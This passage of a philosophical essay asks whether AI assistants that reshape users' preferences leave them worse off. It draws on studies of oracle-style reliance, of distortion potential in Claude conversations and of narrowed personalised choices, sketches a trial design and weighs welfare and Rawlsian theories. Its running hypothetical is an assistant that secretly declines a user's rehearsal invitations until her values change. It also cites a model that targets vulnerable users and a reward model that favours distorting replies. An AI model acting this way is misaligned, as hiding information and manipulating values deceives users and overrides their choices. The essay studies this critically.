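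Much of this agreement has an innocent explanation. Both options were defensible, so people risked little by accepting the agent's, and the agent was good at the job. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. It is reasonable to defer to such a capable agent on a close call. It is less clear that deferring is reasonable on questions about how to live, because an assistant can write excellent code and have no particular insight into what Nadia should care about.

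IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the effect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest otherwise. Twenty professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work, while experts more often slowed down and checked. The results are compatible if expertise helps people catch mistakes, since the analysts had no mistake to catch when both options were sound. Many choices about how to spend one's evenings are also between sound options.

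The analyst trial measured participants' decisions and their accounts of those decisions, using one model, over about an hour. It was small, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Nobody checked a month later whether the analysts still preferred the methods they had been randomly assigned.

### Asking an assistant what to think

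Outside the laboratory, researchers can look at what people ask for. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, say that people use a language model as an *oracle* when they ask it to supply a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question. People can also ask for help in making up their own minds. Their classification has four kinds of task, and Nadia might ask about each in either way:

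| Task | Using the assistant as an oracle | Using it for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Why don't I feel like playing any more? | What are some common reasons for losing interest in an instrument? |
| Judging | Am I letting the quartet down? | How might the others see it? |
| Choosing what to do | Should I go on Thursday? | What are my options for Thursday? |
| Expressing oneself | Write to the viola player and say I can't come. | Here's my message to the viola player. Make it friendlier. |

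Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort messages into these categories. In two public collections of conversations, people asked for an answer more than 90% of the time when they wanted to understand or judge something, but only about 45% of the time when they were choosing what to do. The overall share of oracle requests didn't change significantly in the larger collection, which consists of conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. Such collections are poor at showing trends, though, because the people in them change from month to month.

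Cheng and colleagues collected classifications of 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The odds of a personal question being an oracle request rose by 40% a year (95% confidence interval 20% to 63%). At that rate, someone whose personal questions were 50% oracle requests would reach about 58% a year later. New users joining can't explain this rise, because the study compared each person only with their own earlier behaviour. As a share of all messages, however, oracle requests stayed roughly level, partly because people asked the assistant to write fewer personal messages for them.

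The assistants improved a lot over those years, so people may have deferred more because the advice was better. They may also have learned that a blunt question gets them a list of considerations anyway, and stopped asking for one. The logs show what people requested, but often not whether they followed the answer. The donors were also unusual. Of the 932 people who started the survey, only 139 met the criteria, which included regularly using AI for personal matters, and 52 finished. One donor seemed to rely on AI only temporarily, saying they let it make decisions when they were stressed but liked to work things out for themselves once life returned to normal.

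The donors were bad at describing how they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent way of using it. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, they ranked it low or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. Some may have interpreted the categories differently from how the classifier applied them, but nearly all accepted the analysis as accurate. After seeing it, 25 said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said more than they would like and 4 said less. Nineteen planned to treat AI less as an oracle. On Bruckner's view, which relies on people's own appraisal, those 19 have a complaint about the habit that they couldn't have made before they saw the figures.

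Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out why people make such requests. They asked 520 people to discuss a personal decision either with an AI or with what they believed was another participant. Both groups were talking to AI models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), which played a human in the second group. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the declared AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. People may expect more authoritative answers from an AI, but playing a human also changed what the models wrote, so the difference can't be due to the label alone.

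An assistant that argues with Nadia may encourage as much reliance as one that flatters her. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the third, and the differences between the groups didn't grow over the three weeks. Flattery can do other damage, though. In earlier work that Cheng and colleagues cite, flattering AI made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes, and less willing to apologise after a conflict. These changes in judgements and intentions may or may not last. Cheng and colleagues also cite research on AI companions that found improved mood and less loneliness, but also emotional dependence.

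A developer can test the assistant's replies without involving users. Cheng and colleagues built a classifier that marks a reply as oracular if it gives the user an interpretation, a decision or a script. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, advising them to do one counts as oracular, but giving facts about PhD programmes or encouraging them to reflect doesn't. Two people who marked replies by hand agreed fairly well (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test takes little effort and can be repeated, but it covers only what an assistant writes. The assistant in version B could get a perfect score because it declined Nadia's invitations without ever telling her what to do.

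### Signs of distortion in everyday conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for three ways a conversation could leave a person less in charge of their life. In their example, a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, which distorts her picture of reality. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic growth above nature, which distorts her value judgement. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and send something that doesn't express her view, which distorts her action.

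A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, which they rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking the assistant's opinion counts as mild, regularly using it as the arbiter of right and wrong as moderate, and systematically handing over one's moral judgement as severe. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is generous on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would meet it for everything except severe cases.

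Severe potential for distorting users' view of reality was the most common severe kind, found in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Typically, the assistant enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed, including beliefs about persecution. Severe potential for distorting values or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.076%, because they include moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion.

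Even a severe rating doesn't mean anything went wrong. Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor, who has great power over a patient's decisions and may use it well. They regard deference as harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. For example, someone who asks what to say to a grieving friend may know exactly what she cares about but not how to put it into words.

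They also searched for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048% of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgements in none. Some users who had sent messages the assistant drafted later said things like "it wasn't me".

That zero is weak evidence that assistants don't change users' values. The classifier can find a distorted value judgement only if the user expresses regret or resentment in the same conversation. A user who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so, and a user whose values have changed may have nothing to regret, because she now judges the result by her new values. A single transcript also doesn't show what she valued a year ago. The study would therefore probably have found few or no cases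 even if such changes were common. Nadia's conversations in version B would contain a harmless instruction about easy evenings and some satisfied remarks, which would give a classifier no reason to flag them.

Users' ratings are no substitute for measuring an assistant's effects on their judgements and values. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also used artificial prompts to test a preference model, a type of reward model used in training. Although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for distortion. This test concerns what training would reward and involved no users. The users' higher ratings may also have a more benign explanation, since people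 in trouble may be especially grateful for firm guidance, and may be right to be.

In the feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues don't claim that they caused the increase. Different people may have started giving feedback, or the same people may have come to trust the assistant with more personal problems. Unlike the donated histories, these data don't follow individuals, so they can't show which explanation is right.

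### When the assistant does the choosing

In June 2026, CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* quoted Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist, as saying that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences". *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) reports the two studies behind the remark, in which AI agents chose on people's behalf.

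The first used data from 1,000 Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. GPT-4o was given pairs of pages that a user already followed and chose one page from each pair. When it had a profile of the user, its choices covered a narrower range of topics than random choices from the same pairs (a standardised effect of 0.31). But random choice is a demanding comparison, because people who had to choose between two pages they liked might also have stuck to their favourite topics.

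In the second study, 348 participants picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents running GPT-5-mini did the same for them. Agents with a profile of the participant covered as wide a range of topics as the participant did, but their choices were slightly less varied when measured by how similar the items were (0.18). Agents without a profile made more varied choices than the participants on both measures (0.29). So there is modest evidence that personalisation narrows people's choices.

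The narrowing was stronger when agents chose items one at a time, and when their information about the person came from the same kind of choice. Both conditions apply to Nadia's assistant, which handles invitations as they arrive and learns from her reactions to earlier evenings. When participants chose for themselves, however, personalising the order of the catalogue made almost no difference to what they picked. They could still see everything, as Nadia can in version C.

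These studies measured the agents' choices but did not follow people who watched the chosen films for a year, so it is unknown whether their tastes would have narrowed to match. If their tastes did narrow, users might well not complain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude asked volunteers what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them. The Decoder reports that people whose agents ran on Haiku, a weaker model than Opus, got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Of 28 people who had used both models, 11 preferred their run with Haiku.

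### A trial for Nadia's assistant

None of these studies recorded people's values, gave them an assistant for a year and then compared them with similar people without one. The developer of Nadia's assistant could do something close to this. Studying Nadia alone wouldn't be enough, because she might have tired of the cello anyway. Suppose the developer recruits 800 new users who have a hobby they do with other people and want help with their invitations.

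The developer should tell all participants at the start that the assistant may decline invitations, that they can open a log of what it declined, and that chance will decide which version they get. Secretly hiding invitations would reproduce version B closely, but it would treat volunteers badly. The developer should then randomly assign half the participants to the personalised assistant, which learns from their ratings, and half to an assistant that doesn't learn from ratings and forwards every invitation. Because the participants know what might happen, the trial will probably understate the effect on users who don't. If the budget allows, comparison with a third group on a waiting list would show the effect of the non-personalised assistant.

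Before anyone starts using the assistant, all the participants answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart, so that the developer knows how much their answers vary without it. The questions include how much they would like to go to a rehearsal next week, and which parts of their lives they would least like to lose and why. Participants also rate how a stranger in a short written description felt about her evening, which helps the developer detect changes in how they use the scale. The developer should ask these questions on an ordinary form rather than through the assistant, which might phrase them in a way that favours what it already does.

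They answer again every three months. Because the analysts borrowed arguments, the developer compares their reasons with what the assistant has written to them. A match doesn't prove that the assistant planted a reason, since people also repeat good arguments. But if "I work hard and deserve a rest" is three times as common in the personalised group as in the other, the developer has reason to investigate.

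Everyone receives a real invitation in January and again in December to take part in their hobby, at a convenient time and with people of their own standard. Suppose that 80% of both groups accept in January, and that 48% of the personalised group and 68% of the comparison group accept in December. Acceptance has fallen by 32 percentage points in the personalised group and 12 in the comparison group, so the estimated influence of personalisation is 20 points. With 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 27 points. With 50 in each, it would run from about 1 to 39 points, which is too wide to be much use to the developer.

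An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as the 2% of simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to target. If Nadia's assistant put 2% of its users off their hobbies completely and had no effect on anyone else, acceptance would fall by at most two percentage points, and even the larger trial would probably miss the drop. The developer therefore also needs to look through the logs for users whose assistant declined nearly everything.

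People who refuse the December invitation then see the log of what the assistant declined during the year, and get a second invitation. After that, the developer switches off invitation handling for a random half of the personalised group for two months, and invites everyone once more. The results could follow several patterns:

| What the developer finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ratings of the assistant rise, but both groups accept equally often | It serves people better, or they use the rating scale differently. |
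| Acceptance falls by the same amount in both groups | Something other than personalisation, such as the time of year. |
| Acceptance falls further in the personalised group, but recovers when people see the log | They still wanted to go, but thought that nobody was asking. |
| Acceptance recovers only in the half who spend two months without invitation handling | Their wants had adapted to the evenings that the assistant arranged. |
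| Acceptance doesn't recover | A more lasting change. They may have learned something about themselves, or lost the skill and the friends that made the hobby fun. |

Some participants will stop using the assistant during the year, perhaps because they noticed they had given up something they loved. The developer should send them the December invitation too, and count them in the group the coin flip assigned them to. Otherwise the trial will leave out some of the people who most disliked what was happening, and the personalised assistant will look better than it is.

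A developer that can't wait a year can run the final stage on existing users who agree. The developer switches off invitation handling for a random half of them for two months, then sends everybody the same invitation. If many more people accept in the half without invitation handling, the developer will know that the assistant is keeping some users from things they would otherwise choose to do. This won't reveal what users wanted before they had the assistant.

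## Judge the loss by the user's welfare

Suppose a trial like this one shows that the assistant in version B changed what Nadia wants. By December she no longer wants to play, and she sincerely rates the assistant 4.8. Welfarists think what matters is how well people's lives go for them, so to object they have to show that Nadia's life is going worse for her than it otherwise would be, or that it went worse while her preferences were changing. They disagree about what makes a life go well, so they also disagree about whether she has lost anything.

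### Enjoyment, wants and better-informed wants

*Hedonists* about welfare think that a person's life goes well when she finds it agreeable. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, finds two ideas of pleasure among the classical utilitarians. Bentham thought that all pleasures share a certain feeling, while Sidgwick found nothing common to them except that we regard them as desirable while we have them. On either idea, Nadia's welfare depends on how her evenings seem to her. In spring they may have been flat, because she was still hoping that the other players would call, and a hedonist can count that as a loss. By December she enjoys them, so a hedonist can object only if she would have enjoyed evenings with the cello more.

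*Actual-desire theorists* think that a person's life goes better the more she gets of what she wants, whether or not she finds out that she got it. Suppose Nadia wants the other players to think well of her, and after the fifteenth refusal they decide that she is a snob. Her evenings feel the same as before, so a hedonist sees no loss, but an actual-desire theorist does. An actual-desire theorist also counts each missed cello rehearsal as a loss, but only while Nadia still wants to go.

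The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people wouldn't plug themselves in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Sumner is wary of the example, since people may just be worried about power cuts, but he agrees that we sometimes care about how things are as well as how they seem. He thinks actual-desire theorists make the opposite mistake by holding that an event can benefit you without ever affecting your experience, even after your death. Sumner would presumably deny that the players' low opinion makes Nadia worse off unless it eventually affects her experience.

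*Idealised-desire theorists* measure a person's welfare by her idealised preferences instead of her actual ones. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, does this too, but counts only what people want for their own advantage. If Nadia would want to play once she knew about the invitations and had thought it over, she is worse off in December, however contented she feels. If she would still prefer an easy evening, she has no complaint about December. As with Baber's test, the facts of version B don't settle which is true.

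### Two years of evenings

Suppose that Nadia could spend one evening a week either at a rehearsal or at home. By her January preferences, a rehearsal evening is worth 6 points to her and an easy one 3. (Her ratings rise anyway, because she gives them when she is tired and has just learned that the evening is free.) After 26 weeks at home her preferences change, and an easy evening is then worth 7. Her totals over two years are:

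- with the assistant's influence: 26 × 3 + 78 × 7 = 624
- without it: 104 × 6 = 624

The assistant makes her lose 3 points a week for 26 weeks, or 78 points, and she then regains one point a week for 78 weeks. She breaks even after two years and is 52 points ahead by the end of the third. If the assistant changed her preferences in 13 weeks instead, she would lose less and break even after one year. The same calculation, with more extreme numbers, favoured converting Bob to conspiracy theories.

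As with Bob, the sum is valid only if a point means the same before and after the change. Economists usually measure the strength of preferences by asking which gambles a person would accept. Those choices show how large one difference is compared with another for a person with fixed preferences, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the later 7 is worth 5 on the January scale, Nadia's total is 26 × 3 + 78 × 5 = 468, and she never catches up.

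One remedy is to score every set of preferences on the same scale. In *Equal Opportunity, Equality, and Responsibility*, Voorhoeve assigns 1 to the life a person considers best and 0 to the life they consider worst. If an artist finds his present life exactly as attractive as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst, his present life scores 0.8. These scores are comparable only by stipulation, because anyone whose dreams come true scores 1, whether those dreams were modest or enormous.

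If we drop the assumption altogether, we can still say that Nadia lost 78 points in the first 26 weeks, because her January preferences apply to both kinds of evening. We can't say whether she gained or lost after that. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that we could still rank a life a person would like above one she would dislike or feel nothing about. That ranking doesn't help here, since Nadia would like either life. He sees no need to drop the assumption, though, because people compare how strongly different people feel all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

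Adding up weeks further assumes that a user's welfare over a period is the sum of her welfare in each week. *Well-Being and Time* distinguishes how well someone is doing at a moment from how well a longer period goes for her, and two pleasant years might go better or worse for her than the sum of their evenings suggests.

### Which Nadia should judge

The totals of 624 use whichever preferences Nadia has at the time. We could instead use one set throughout. Suppose a rehearsal evening is worth only 2 to her after the change.

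| Preferences used to score the two years | With the assistant's influence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 624 | 624 |
| Her January preferences throughout | 104 × 3 = 312 | 104 × 6 = 624 |
| Her changed preferences throughout | 104 × 7 = 728 | 104 × 2 = 208 |

Voorhoeve argues that no choice of this kind is satisfactory, so we shouldn't define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. He distinguishes *limited preferences*, which rank situations while the person's tastes and values stay fixed, from *extended preferences*, which also rank the tastes and values she might have. Two food lovers may rank every dish identically, although one would happily swap his love of food for a love of music. Nadia's 6 and 3 are limited preferences. In January she may also hope to keep loving music and dread becoming someone who doesn't miss it. A developer could find out by asking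 her at the start whether she would mind no longer wanting to play a year later.

Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences have to count, because someone who didn't care what he came to value couldn't be committed to an art, a cause or a friend. But extended preferences can change too. Paul, a struggling artist, scores his present life at 0.8, and life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would score the banker's life at 1. If we judge the change by his later preferences, he gains 0.2, but we ignore his wish to remain the kind of person he is. This is close to John Rawls's objection that such comparisons treat people as ready to trade any aim for more satisfaction. If we judge the change by his earlier preferences, he loses 0.5, and we go on measuring a contented banker by values he has given up. Averaging the two doesn't solve the problem, because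 it implies that after thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, Paul would benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, although he sees no point in them.

Bykvist would reject Paul's earlier opinion of banking as irrelevant. In one of his examples, a philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist compares how much the Oxford philosopher would like his life with how much the fiddler would like his. What either of them thinks of the other life doesn't matter, because he isn't living it. On this view, a settled life of easy evenings, worth 7 each to the Nadia who has them, is better than a settled life of rehearsals worth 6. (Bykvist assumes that people's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so his view doesn't cover the 26 weeks before the change.)

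Bykvist's view has an uncomfortable consequence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person would rather be left alone, both before and after being influenced. Yet she gives being left alone a score of only 5 beforehand, and being influenced a score of 20 afterwards. If we treat these as scores for whole lives, Bykvist has to say that the influenced life is better. He accepts such verdicts because he thinks a life a person would like is better than one she would be indifferent to. The position is consistent, but a developer could use it to justify making users easier to please even if they objected both before and after.

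Voorhoeve sets aside preference changes that result from coercion, oppression, damage to a person's thinking or unduly limiting circumstances, so the argument applies most clearly to version C. In version B the assistant limited what Nadia could choose, which may be a reason to give her later preferences less weight. But we can't tell from her preferences alone when circumstances are unduly limiting.

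### A better-informed Nadia

The usual repair is to count only the wants that would survive full information. Bykvist doubts that this would bring the earlier and later person into agreement. It can do so when someone wants something only on the condition that she will still want it later. A bachelor, for example, may lose interest in marrying when he learns that he wouldn't like being married. But ideals don't usually depend on that condition. Someone can want to be honest in ten years' time even if by then she has become dishonest and likes it. If music is an ideal for Nadia, even with all the facts she might object in January to the person she will be in December, and feel no regret once she is that person.

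Hiding facts from Nadia doesn't change whether she would go to rehearsals if she knew them. But the assistant can also influence how she would respond to those facts. After a year of easy evenings, she might read the whole list of declined invitations and not mind.

Arneson's version of the theory is especially vulnerable to this. He distinguishes the *first-best* preferences a person would have if ideal reflection could correct her without any burden from *second-best* ones, which take account of how stubborn her actual preferences are, how burdensome it would be to change them and whether anyone is likely to try. If a man's taste for cheap thrills is firmly fixed, a friend who wants to do him good should give him jug wine for his birthday, even though he would ideally prefer a volume of Shelley. This is sensible advice about presents, but it also means that the more firmly an assistant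 fixes Nadia's taste for easy evenings, the more her second-best preferences favour them. She would have a complaint against the assistant if it had only partly changed her, but would lose that complaint once the change was complete.

*Ideal-adviser* theorists ask what a fully informed version of Nadia would want the actual Nadia to pursue. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that the actual person may have no reason to care what her adviser wants. For example, someone who freely lists her friends' faults may lack the empathy to see how much it hurts them. Her fully informed adviser must have that empathy, but without it she may be as unmoved by the adviser as a chocolate-hater is by a chocolate-lover. The second is that nobody could fully appreciate very different lives and still have a personality of her own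 to choose with, because appreciating a life of close attention to others already takes a different kind of person from appreciating a life of determined obtuseness.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument by asking how the adviser could learn what each life is like. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she already knows too much to live the later ones as an ordinary person would. If she forgets each life before the next, she may reach contradictory verdicts. Gwern replies that this defeats the approach only if the adviser must never make a mistake, and that no moral theory could meet that demand. Norlin likewise thinks Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. These replies seem good enough for Nadia's case,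 because she has to compare only two lives and has lived a version of each.

The assistant creates a different difficulty, because we have to decide whether to inform the January Nadia or the December Nadia. An adviser based on the December Nadia starts with tastes that the assistant helped to form. One based on the January Nadia avoids this, but Rosati's first objection then applies, since the December Nadia may not care what her former self would say. Norlin suggests requiring only as much information as the person is capable of having, and reports that Rosati herself writes of ordinary conditions in which someone is free of distress and aware of the available information. This standard is more realistic, but an assistant that answers Nadia's messages partly controls what information is available to her.

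Correcting a person's wants at all also needs a justification. A reader commenting on Gwern's post quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who compares it to making sure a watch's battery is charged. We check the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If wanting something is what makes it good for Nadia, there seems to be no similar reason to correct what she wants. A theorist who dismisses her December wants as unreliable therefore seems to assume that something other than her wants determines what is good for her. One possible answer is that the correction is meant to find out which wants are really hers.

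### Happiness that is her own

Sumner's later theory, in *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), is that welfare consists in authentic happiness. As Petersen (2008) explains in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, happiness is authentic in this sense only if it doesn't rest on false beliefs about things that matter to the person and isn't the product of influences such as indoctrination, coercion or exploitation.

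Under the first condition, Sumner thinks that someone is well enough informed if no further information would change how she evaluates her life. He considers a businessman who dies happy, not knowing that his wife was unfaithful, his children were after the car and his partner was embezzling. Had the businessman found out, he might have called those years a farce or decided that they were great anyway. Sumner thinks there is no single correct reaction, because it "is surely up to us". The same test would apply to Nadia, who believes that nobody asks her to play any more. Her contentment amounted to welfare if the list of invitations wouldn't bother her, but not if it would dismay her.

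Petersen complains that Sumner doesn't say which of a person's later assessments counts. Nadia might be furious when she first sees the list and find it funny by Easter. An assistant makes this problem worse, because she might well ask it what to think. It could give her every fact and still steer how she interprets them, as the coding agent steered the analysts who could see all the data.

The second condition ought to rule that out, but Sumner had other people in mind, such as the "hopeless beggar" and the "dominated housewife", who never had the chance to form values of their own. Nadia had that chance and used it to become a cellist. Sumner leaves open exactly what autonomy is. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that some philosophers also require that an autonomous person has not undergone certain kinds of manipulation. The assistant can't corrupt this standard later by winning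 Nadia over more completely, because that doesn't change the methods it used. But someone still has to decide which influences count as manipulation, and Nadia may disagree with the decision. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* describes this as a general problem for theorists who want to give the individual the final say about her own good and also sort her sound attitudes from her flawed ones.

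If happiness has to be authentic to count at all, some odd results follow. Petersen imagines a man who points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. The gun is a toy, but you don't know that and are terrified. Your terror rests on a false belief, so Sumner seems committed to saying that it isn't bad for you at the time. Similarly, if Nadia's enjoyment of her evenings doesn't count, a developer who made them dull would take nothing from her. Counting her enjoyment at less than its full value would be more plausible, but then we need to know how much less.

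### Giving her earlier wants some weight

Another repair is to give Nadia's January preferences some weight when we score the later evenings. If they get a quarter of the weight, an easy evening after the change is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 7 = 6. That is what a rehearsal would have been worth if she had never changed, so she never makes up the 78 points she lost. If they get a tenth, an easy evening is worth 6.6, and she makes up the loss after three years instead of two.

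The assistant cannot change in June what Nadia wanted in January, so this standard is harder to corrupt than the others. But it is also a mild form of lock-in, since it counts against version C as much as version B, and against anybody who has left a religion. Arneson suggests a way to tell such cases apart. If a Buddhist becomes a Hindu after reflection that brings him closer to ideal rationality, he thinks his new values matter more than his old ones, and we should discount the old ones to match. Nadia's January preferences would then have little weight in version C, if she thought well about what she was refusing, and more in version B, where she had no occasion to think about it.

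This is probably the best of the repairs, but it requires judging how well she thought, which is hard if the assistant took part in her thinking. It would also be little help to someone who has used an assistant since she was twelve, because the assistant may have influenced all her earlier wants.

### The options she has left

Arneson's 1989 paper on equality proposes *equal opportunity for welfare*, which concerns what people could get rather than what they have. He argues against equal resources with the example of Smith and Jones, who have equal resources and similar tastes. Smith has to spend most of his share on expensive crutches, so the two aren't equal in any way worth caring about. Arneson also rejects equal welfare as the aim. If two people in the same position gamble for high stakes and one of them loses, justice doesn't require the winner to restore the loser's welfare.

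To measure a person's opportunity, he imagines a decision tree that begins when she reaches adulthood. Each branch is a choice she might make, with its possible outcomes, and leads to further choices, so each path through the tree is a complete life she might lead. For each path, he adds up how well she could expect it to satisfy her second-best preferences, including any preferences about the range of options she faces along the way. Two people have equivalent trees if their best paths are worth the same, their next-best paths are worth the same, and so on.

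Arneson adds a condition to the trees because people differ in how well they can use their options. They may not know that an option exists, may be poor at choosing, or may lack the strength of character to carry a choice through. The condition is met if people are equally able to "negotiate" their options, if better options make up for a lower ability, or if people are themselves responsible for any difference in ability. In a 1995 postscript, he gives guardrails at cliff edges as an example of help for people who are less careful.

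To see how a satisfied user could have lost something, compare two Nadias at the end of the second year, both of whom value an easy evening at 7. In version B the quartet has replaced her, and she is badly out of practice. In version C she refused the invitations herself, but suppose that she still practises now and then and the others would have her back. Suppose also that each has a one-in-four chance of tiring of easy evenings next year. If that happens, an easy evening will be worth 2 to her and a rehearsal 6. The expected value of an evening next year is:

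- if she can return to the quartet: 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 6 = 6.75
- if she can't: 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.75

The Nadia who can't return has lost a point per evening, or 52 over the year, although today she is as satisfied as the Nadia who can. A developer could look for such losses by checking whether users can still go back to what they gave up. A familiar weakness of the calculation is that it adds up points from different sets of preferences. Arneson acknowledges in a footnote that, because preferences change, the most prudent choice isn't simply the one with the highest expected satisfaction over a lifetime, but he doesn't say how to identify that choice.

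The requirement about using options also counts against version B. Nadia could have rung the other players at any time, but she thought they had lost interest. Her assistant had made her less able to use that option.

Whether she has a claim in justice depends partly on her own responsibility. Arneson thinks people should bear the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices. In version C, that includes any damage her refusals do to her chances of playing again. In version B, she asked for easy evenings but could hardly have foreseen that the assistant would refuse rehearsals without telling her. She isn't fully responsible for her new tastes either. Arneson says people's preferences never result entirely from things within their control, though people can sometimes change them now, at some sacrifice. Someone who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste has no claim to extra help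 satisfying it, but someone who can't use his legs isn't to blame for having aims that require them.

Nadia's new taste is easier to satisfy, however, which generally improves a person's prospects, so the theory supports only a limited objection on her behalf. Her loss in the example comes entirely from the one-in-four chance that she will tire of easy evenings. If the assistant could make sure that she never did, she would lose nothing, unless she also cared about having the choice. And since the norm is about how people compare with one another, an assistant that narrowed everybody's options equally wouldn't violate it. A welfarist would have to object instead that everyone's prospects were worse.

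Arneson saw part of the problem. In another footnote, he says that an approach based on satisfying preferences seems to need an account of healthy preference formation that isn't itself based on preferences. That account might include developing and using certain capacities, which would then have value even if it didn't add to the person's satisfaction. The capacity to reconsider how one spends one's evenings is plausibly one of them. Arneson later gave up preference satisfaction as a theory of welfare and adopted a list of objective goods, as he recounts in his *Description of Research*.

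## Judge the loss by the user's resources and liberties

A welfarist could say less on Nadia's behalf the more completely the assistant in version B won her over. Resource egalitarians avoid this difficulty because they don't ask how satisfied she is. They think justice concerns people's shares of resources and liberties, and that what people make of those shares is their own responsibility. The merits of a complaint about Nadia's share would therefore be the same if her rating were 1 instead of 4.8.

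### What people need in order to change their minds

In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, the philosopher John Rawls says a fair share consists of *primary goods*, the background conditions and all-purpose means that people generally need to form and pursue a conception of the good.

| Primary good | What people need it for, according to Rawls |
|---|---|
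| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, conscience and association | Deciding on a conception of the good, revising it and pursuing it; developing a sense of justice |
| Freedom of movement and choice of occupation, with diverse opportunities | Pursuing their aims, and acting on a decision to change them |
| The powers of responsible positions | Using their capacities to govern themselves and work with others |
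| Income and wealth | Achieving all sorts of ends, whatever these happen to be |
| The social bases of self-respect | A sense of their own worth, and the confidence to pursue their aims |

These reasons depend on Rawls's view of citizens as having two highest-order interests. The first is in having and using a sense of justice. The second is in having and using the capacity to decide on a conception of the good, revise it and rationally pursue it. Both rank above their interest in advancing their current aims. In December Nadia may not want to reconsider anything, but on this view she still has an interest in being able to, and an assistant can't remove that interest by making her content.

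A user may ask why she should care about an interest she doesn't feel. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1985) says he is looking for a basis on which citizens with different religions and philosophies can agree, not for a truth about the nature of persons. That answer suits a constitution better than a product, because he designed primary goods for judging a society's main institutions and says other comparisons call for other standards. We choose birthday presents by what our friends would like, for example, and doctors go by what their patients medically need. An assistant planning someone's day is more like a friend choosing a present than like an institution, so applying Rawls to it is an inference. That inference becomes stronger if most people come to rely on assistants to hear about jobs, clubs and each other, because assistants would then help determine people's opportunities much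 as institutions do.

Under this theory, a user's preference for easy evenings doesn't count against her. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which applies Rawls's ideas to AI systems rather than to their users, points out that a citizen may make her own welfare her whole aim and still have an equal claim to the means of pursuing it.

Rawls even expects people to adapt. In his example, one person is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines. The wine lover has no claim to a larger income, because the other person has presumably adjusted her tastes over the years to what she could expect to afford, and it would be unfair to make her pay for his lack of foresight. Arneson adds another example in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, where how well people organise their love lives is no concern of social justice, provided they have their fair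 share to begin with.

On this account, nothing is wrong with a preference that has adapted to a fair share. If Nadia got used to playing less because other musicians needed the studio too, she did what Rawls asks of everyone. In version B she got used to less than her fair share, since the rehearsals were available to her all along and no one else had a better claim to her place.

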